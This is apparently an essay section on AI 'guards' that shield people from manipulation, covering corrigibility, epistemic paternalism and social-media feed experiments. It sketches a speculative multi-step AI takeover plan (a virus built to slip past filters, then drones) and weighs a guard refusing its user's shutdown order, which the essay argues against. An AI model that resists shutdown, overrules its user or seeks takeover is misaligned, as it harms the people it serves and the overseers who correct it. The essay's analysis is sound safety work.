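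The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that attackers usually have to take several steps, and defenders can detect them at any one. If an attack takes five steps and each has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, defenders will notice it about two times in three. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts would still have a 98% chance of completing at least one unnoticed, so defenders have to learn from the first alarm and block the attempts that follow. The same report describes a contest held by DARPA, an American military research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%.

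Software is also the easiest of the three to repair after a failure. A hospital with a recent backup can restore its records, though patients may die during the interruption. The teacher's values have no backup, so if a manipulator changes them without her noticing, she may tell her guard to stop interfering, and then later improvements to the guard will not protect her. Such a failure has little effect on anyone else unless it happens to a president or to millions of people at once.

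### Strength in one field, weakness in another

An attacker can choose the field where the defence is weakest, so average protection across fields is a poor measure of safety. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success through biology, 1% through software and 30% through persuasion. An attacker who picks the best option succeeds 30% of the time, and would still do so if the chance of success through biology fell to 0.1%.

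The fields also depend on each other. Buterin's conditions for biological defence include secure computers and a public that still wants protection. Computer security also depends on biological defence, since a plague would keep home the engineers who install security patches. A reader named Viliam, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, described how a hostile AI might exploit this over several years. It would first make preparing for disaster seem foolish and distract people with other issues. It would then design a virus that slips past the filters it has helped to produce, and finally release the virus while poisoning the water and sending drones after survivors. Each part is speculative, but defences planned separately for each field would be badly prepared for a combined attack.

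A strong defence in one field can help more when an attacker has to succeed in all of them. To take over permanently, an AI might have to keep people from organizing, break into their defences and kill or subdue them. If it has a 30% chance at each of these and the chances are independent, it succeeds at all three only 2.7% of the time. If any one were enough, it would succeed 66% of the time. Buterin's optimism is most reasonable for an AI that needs a complete and sudden victory. In practice, though, the chances would not be independent, because an AI that had persuaded people to abandon their defences would find the rest much easier.

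## How much authority over people's inputs protection requires

An AI that can persuade people to give up their defences doesn't have to break through them, so a protective AI has to keep working even after the person it protects has begun to doubt it. If it only gives advice, someone already under a manipulator's influence can ignore it. But if it blocks messages, it decides what the person can learn, and they may never find out that it was wrong to block something.

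Advice can fail even when nobody has manipulated the person receiving it. In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people stubbornly overestimate their own reasoning and see why others should take intellectual advice without seeing why they should take it themselves.

### The order to switch off

Suppose the retired teacher's friend spends several weeks saying how sad it is that a machine reads their letters and asking whether the teacher still makes her own decisions, but never attacks the guard directly. One evening the teacher calmly tells the guard to switch itself off and gives sensible reasons. The guard could obey, wait a few days, consult people she named in advance, or refuse.

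| Response | If the friend has manipulated her | If she has simply had enough of the guard | What an attacker would try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | She loses her protection at once | She gets what she asked for | Talk her into giving the order |
| Delay | She has time for second thoughts | She waits a few days | Keep reassuring her until the time is up |
| Consult | Someone outside the friendship can object | She has to explain herself to others | Turn her against those people |
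| Refuse | She stays protected unless she buys another phone | She can't get rid of the guard | Corrupt a guard that nobody can remove |

Most people who switch off a guard will have ordinary reasons, such as too many false alarms. Suppose 2% of orders to switch it off result from manipulation, and the guard flags 80% of those but also 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 orders, it will flag 114, and only 16 of them will come from manipulated people. If the guard refused every order it flagged, it would protect those 16 people but also overrule 98 who had not been manipulated.

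Waiting three days is a much smaller imposition on the 98. But a patient swindler can outlast a delay, so the wait should include a call to somebody else. The guardian angels that Forethought describes could work this way, since they can suggest a cooling-off period or a second opinion and can also alert a trusted outsider.

The teacher's daughter is an obvious person to call, but she may expect to inherit the savings, and the friend may already have hinted at this. Naming two people with different interests would be safer. They could be allowed to extend the delay once, but not to keep the guard running indefinitely.

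When a person tries to switch off a protective AI, refusing is the most dangerous response, because it removes the last check on a bad system. An AI built to refuse would do so even if it secretly served someone else, which is when the person has the best reason to switch it off.

The order also doesn't have to take effect all at once. The guard could stop reading the teacher's mail immediately but keep a limit on large payments to new recipients for three more days. She could talk to her friend all night and believe every word, but she couldn't send her savings until the limit ended. This gives the guard authority over one irreversible action but not over what she reads. Like other limits on actions, it works better against fraud than against attempts to change what someone values.

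### Present wishes and wishes on reflection

The right response also depends on whether the guard should serve the teacher's current wishes or those she would have on reflection. Dai and Christiano disagreed about this in the discussion of Christiano's account of the strategy-stealing assumption.

Dai argued that people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist pursuing their real goals. He expected an AI that respects those mistakes to do worse than one that corrects them, and unaligned AIs to take advantage. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may see that the opponent is getting into a better position, but can only fix this by letting another AI choose every move.

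Christiano replied that he wanted AI to follow what people would want on reflection about fairly immediate matters, such as staying in control, being well informed and acquiring resources to use later. People can't always tell whether they are in control, so he thought it made little sense for an AI to go by their current opinion. The teacher, for example, feels fully in control when she gives the order.

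Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Dai understood the original aim of corrigibility to be that someone could always press the off switch. He pointed out that an AI that follows what it thinks a person would want on reflection will resist that person's attempt to shut it down if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that they would want it to keep running.

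Christiano accepted that whether such an AI allowed correction would depend on what people want on reflection. He added that it might be wise, for robustness, to make AI always accept correction, even where people would on reflection prefer otherwise. He also thought that if a well-calibrated AI did decline correction, it should be right on average. But if guards refused 100,000 orders to switch off and were right 90% of the time, they would wrongly refuse 10,000 people who meant what they said.

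To be right on average, the AI must also know how people should reflect and whose reflection to imagine. Dai doubted that either would be easy to learn. For fraud, it hardly matters whether the AI imagines the teacher reflecting as she is tonight or as she was two months ago, because she would discover the truth about the trading site either way. If the friend had instead won her over to a political cause, the case would raise the same problem as the student's religious conversion.

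Christiano acknowledged that reflection may also fail to reveal what a person really wants. On reflection, someone might turn out to be selfish and hold values opposed to her present ones. Given these doubts, his suggestion that AI accept correction in every case seems the better rule for a guard, perhaps with a delay of a few days. Even when that rule goes wrong, the person can still change her mind again.

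### Agreeing in advance

The teacher could avoid some of this difficulty by giving instructions before she meets the friend. For example, she might tell the guard to wait a week and ring her sister if she orders it off within three months of meeting someone online. The guard would then be enforcing her own decision.

The classic example of binding oneself is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. A collection of essays also called *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, eds., 2020) includes more ordinary cases. Jurors, and scientists running blinded experiments, accept a role in which others withhold information that might bias them.

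These arrangements guard against a known danger and end at a clear point. Ulysses could expect to be grateful once the singing stopped. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, then makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He may have grown greedy, or he may have learned something about farming since he signed.

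A guard that always put a person's earlier wishes ahead of their current ones would hold them to whatever they believed on the day they installed it. Advance instructions are therefore easiest to defend when they name a particular danger and apply for a short time. "Don't let me send my savings to someone I have never met" is a reasonable instruction. An instruction like "Don't let me change my religion" is harder to defend because the guard would have to favor the person's earlier beliefs over their later ones.

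### Interfering without consent

Philosophers call a practice epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good, which usually means giving them truer or better-founded beliefs. A guard is not paternalistic in this sense while it follows the teacher's instructions, but it becomes so if it keeps blocking messages after she withdraws her consent.

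The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991. His central example was a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. Jurors may accept their role willingly, but nobody asks whether they want to hear about a particular conviction. As Bernal and Axtell explain, Goldman thought the legitimacy of such control depends on who exercises it, how powerful they are, how far it extends, and what rights citizens have.

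A court meets these conditions fairly well. Its rules are public, its exclusions apply to a single case, and the defence lawyer knows what the jury hasn't heard and can appeal. A guard that silently filtered all of someone's mail for years would do much worse on each condition.

Ahlstrom-Vij defends a broader role for interference, arguing that less freedom to inquire is often better. He holds that epistemically paternalistic practices are meant to make it easier to form beliefs in an informed way. But one of his conditions puts the burden of proof on those who interfere. A guard can often meet that burden for fraud, because past cases show what usually happens, but it would struggle to do so for an argument about immigration or the existence of God.

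John Stuart Mill objected to ordinary paternalism partly because outsiders know too little about a person's circumstances. The same objection applies to withholding evidence, whose value to someone depends on what else they know. Suppose the guard hides a misleading article that blames the teacher's sleeping tablet for dementia. The article also correctly mentions that the tablet reacts badly with grapefruit juice, which she drinks every morning. The guard has no information about her drinking the juice, so in protecting her from a false belief about dementia, it also keeps her from learning something more important.

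Telling her the article's main claim is wrong, but still letting her read it, would avoid this problem. But too much advice can also be intrusive. The philosopher George Tsai gives the example of a father who wants his daughter to study law instead of philosophy and overwhelms her with reasons. Even if every reason is good, he crowds out her own thinking because he doesn't trust her to decide. A guard that answered each friendly message with six warnings would intrude in much the same way.

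Control is more worrying when one organization exercises it over many people. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* argues that the governments and companies powerful enough to control information widely seem the least suited to having that power. Contributors to Bernal and Axtell's edited collection disagree about how serious this is. Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel consider Facebook's efforts against fake news paternalistic but permissible. Lee Basham argues that democracies don't effectively restrain political uses of such power, and that officials who have lost the public's trust use crises to justify it.

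Personal guards would spread this power more widely if people chose different guards and set them up in different ways. If nearly everyone kept the default settings of guards from two or three companies, those companies would have much the same control as a large social media platform.

### Filters and moral progress

When many people have guards, the guards also affect what people say to each other. Dai had this concern about the filter he had sketched for flagging unusual messages. People naturally change their minds, so the filter would also have to predict which changes are natural.

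Suppose Dai reached an unexpected moral conclusion and wanted to discuss it with Christiano. Dai's AI might warn him that the message would make Christiano's AI suspect an attacker had compromised him, and that Christiano's AI might block him now or in future. Dai's AI would then ask whether he still wanted to send the message. Many people would decide to keep quiet. Dai concluded that the filters' expectations would then drive moral progress more than human reasoning would.

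A filter trained on the letters of slave-owning merchants, for example, might have flagged the first letter to call slavery a crime. It could have held back the idea without stopping every such letter. If each person who adopts a new moral view persuades 1.5 others on average, the view spreads. If filters block or discourage 40% of those conversations, the average falls to 0.9 and the view dies out. Filters are attractive against manipulative ideologies for the same reason, so it matters a great deal whether they can distinguish a manipulative ideology from a new moral view.

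Dai also feared that early mistakes could become permanent. People who wanted to correct the filters would have to work together, but they couldn't tell whether a colleague was trying to improve the models or change them as part of an attack. A sincere proposal to trust unexpected opinions more would look like a hostile one. Retraining a filter on the messages it had let through could make matters worse, because the views it had suppressed would look even rarer.

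Christiano preferred a guard that judged messages by their effects. Such a guard would pass the merchant's letter if it led readers towards a sound conclusion, even if it sounded strange coming from the merchant. But Christiano conceded that his proposal would look a lot like Dai's filter for the conversations Dai had in mind. Recognizing a sound moral conclusion is also one of the hardest tasks for a guard.

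Christiano's fallback of postponing contested moral questions would also limit the damage. He expected the dangerous period to last very little calendar time, so an overly strict filter would delay moral progress without ending it. He worried more about whether people would stop arguing in the meantime than about whether communities could trust each other again afterwards.

Postponement works best for questions that can wait, such as what to do with distant galaxies. But the arrival of powerful AI would raise moral questions that people have to answer quickly, including who may command it and what it may do in a war. Leaving those questions open would favour whoever already held power. A filter that kept out new arguments in the meantime would protect those in power from criticism as well as the public from manipulation.

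### A week with reordered feeds

An experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign showed that even mild control over people's inputs can alter affective polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied 1,256 people who had agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

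A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of them counted as polarizing. For the first three days, the extension only took measurements. For the next seven, it moved polarizing posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others. Two control groups kept their normal feeds.

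By the end, people who had seen fewer polarizing posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. The estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 points and 0.17 to 4.79 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-run trend in hostility between American parties, though the changes look large in years partly because that trend moves slowly.

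The extension made participants' feelings colder by adding only about 11 posts a day, when they typically saw about 158. Most participants (74.2%) said they hadn't noticed it affecting their experience. The changes also had no significant effect on how much people used X, so a platform could make them without seeing an obvious drop in use.

*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, from Northeastern Global News, reports that the researchers reordered posts instead of removing them because they were concerned about censorship, according to Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers. People shown fewer polarizing posts could still reach the rest by scrolling far enough. Reordering is therefore a weaker power than filtering, yet it shifted political feelings in both directions. A protective AI loyal to its user could reorder a feed to make it less hostile, but a disloyal one could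 use almost the same software to make it more hostile.

This evidence covers small changes over one week. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the change in feelings lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the later one. Only people with a certain amount of politics in their feeds could take part, and people who rarely see political posts might respond differently.

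Controlling what people see in a feed may affect them even after the control ends. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

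Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Switching the algorithm on or off didn't significantly change hostility between the parties. This seems to conflict with the reordering experiment, but that experiment reordered polarizing posts specifically, while this one compared two complete feeds that differed in many ways. For a guard, the lasting effect matters more. If the guard has spent five years influencing whom the teacher listens to, switching it off won't restore the acquaintances and opinions she might otherwise have had.

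### When refusing endangers others

So far the teacher has mainly been risking her own money, but someone who refuses to stay at home with a dangerous infection puts other people at risk. Mill opposed forcing people to do things for their own good but accepted that society may use force to prevent harm to others. A guard's authority over infection therefore needs a different justification from its authority over what someone reads.

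Even then, compulsion isn't always necessary. Suppose isolation cuts the number of people an infected person infects to a third, as Buterin assumed for his alerts, and a share *c* of infected people comply. If the original reproduction number is *R*, the new one is

*R* × (1 − *c* + *c*/3)

When *R* is 2, the outbreak shrinks as long as more than 75% of people comply with isolation, so compulsion isn't needed if 80% would stay at home willingly. When *R* is 2.5, more than 90% have to comply. Compulsion could raise compliance from 80% to that level, but so might paying people for lost wages. When *R* is 4, isolation can't stop the outbreak even if everyone complies, so compulsion can only slow it.

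Software updates raise a similar problem, because an attacker who takes over an unpatched computer can use it to attack others. Forcing an update is risky when the computer controls a dialysis machine or a pump, since the update may break it. A network could instead refuse to connect the computer until its owner installs the update or shows that the computer is safe without it. This resembles quarantine more than compulsory treatment, because it limits the computer's contact with others without taking control of it. But it works poorly for a hospital that can't operate offline, which would need help with testing and a longer deadline.

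Persuasion can spread harm to other people too. A swindler who gains control of the teacher's account could write to everyone she knows, and in Dai's example the target of the manipulation goes on to convert his friends. But isolating people with manipulated beliefs is harder to justify than isolating people with an infection, because a laboratory can test for a virus and most infections end within days or weeks. No test reliably separates someone a manipulator has deceived from someone who has heard a good argument, and nobody could say when the isolation should end. Governments that isolated people for manipulated beliefs would be enforcing the filters Dai feared.

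A narrower measure would protect the teacher's contacts nearly as well. Their guards could check any request for money from her account and deliver her opinions untouched.

### Limits on a guard's authority

A guard that does more than advise could keep a log of every message it has withheld, altered or moved down a feed, with its reasons. The reordering experiment suggests that people can't rely on noticing such changes. Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents provide an audit trail showing what evidence they used, how they weighed conflicting evidence and what would make their conclusion wrong. They also warn that an agent may decide some information is too complex or distressing for its user, and so cut the user off from unfamiliar views. One such decision might look harmless, but a log showing 200 of them in a month would be a good reason to change the settings.

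Few people would read a long log, so the guard could give the teacher a monthly summary and let an auditor of her choice examine the rest. The log would need strong protection, because it would contain much of her private correspondence and an attacker could use it to learn which messages had got through.

People should also be able to open what the guard has blocked. A short explanation and perhaps a few minutes' wait would make them less likely to do so on impulse. This makes filtering more like advice and gives it the same weakness, since the friend can phone the teacher and tell her exactly where to look. But it also means that a mistaken guard can't permanently keep something from her. For physical protection, the equivalent is access to the evidence. Someone in quarantine should be able to see the test result, though nobody needs a sample of the virus that an air filter caught.

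Expiry dates limit the harm from mistakes that nobody notices. If a guard wrongly blocks two people a month and never reconsiders, it will cut off 120 people in five years. If each block lapses after 30 days unless there is new evidence, only about two of them will be blocked at any time. A patient swindler could wait out the 30 days, so the guard should keep its evidence and warn the teacher if the swindler writes again. Her advance instructions should lapse too, perhaps every year, so that she has to decide whether she still agrees with them. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests, though, that the effects of a block may remain after it ends.

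Someone other than the guard has to hear appeals. For a blocked message, this could be a person the teacher has named or an AI from another company, although similar models often make the same mistakes. Senders also need a right of appeal, because the teacher may not know that the guard has blocked her nephew, but he will notice that she has stopped answering. Attackers could flood the system with appeals, so senders might have to pay a small deposit, refunded unless the appeal was fraudulent. For quarantine, a second test within a day would help more than a court hearing a month later.

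All of these limits require a record that the guard can't alter. A disloyal guard that writes its own log can leave out the message that matters. A separate program, preferably from another maker, would have to copy each message before the guard reads it and compare the copy with what reaches the teacher.
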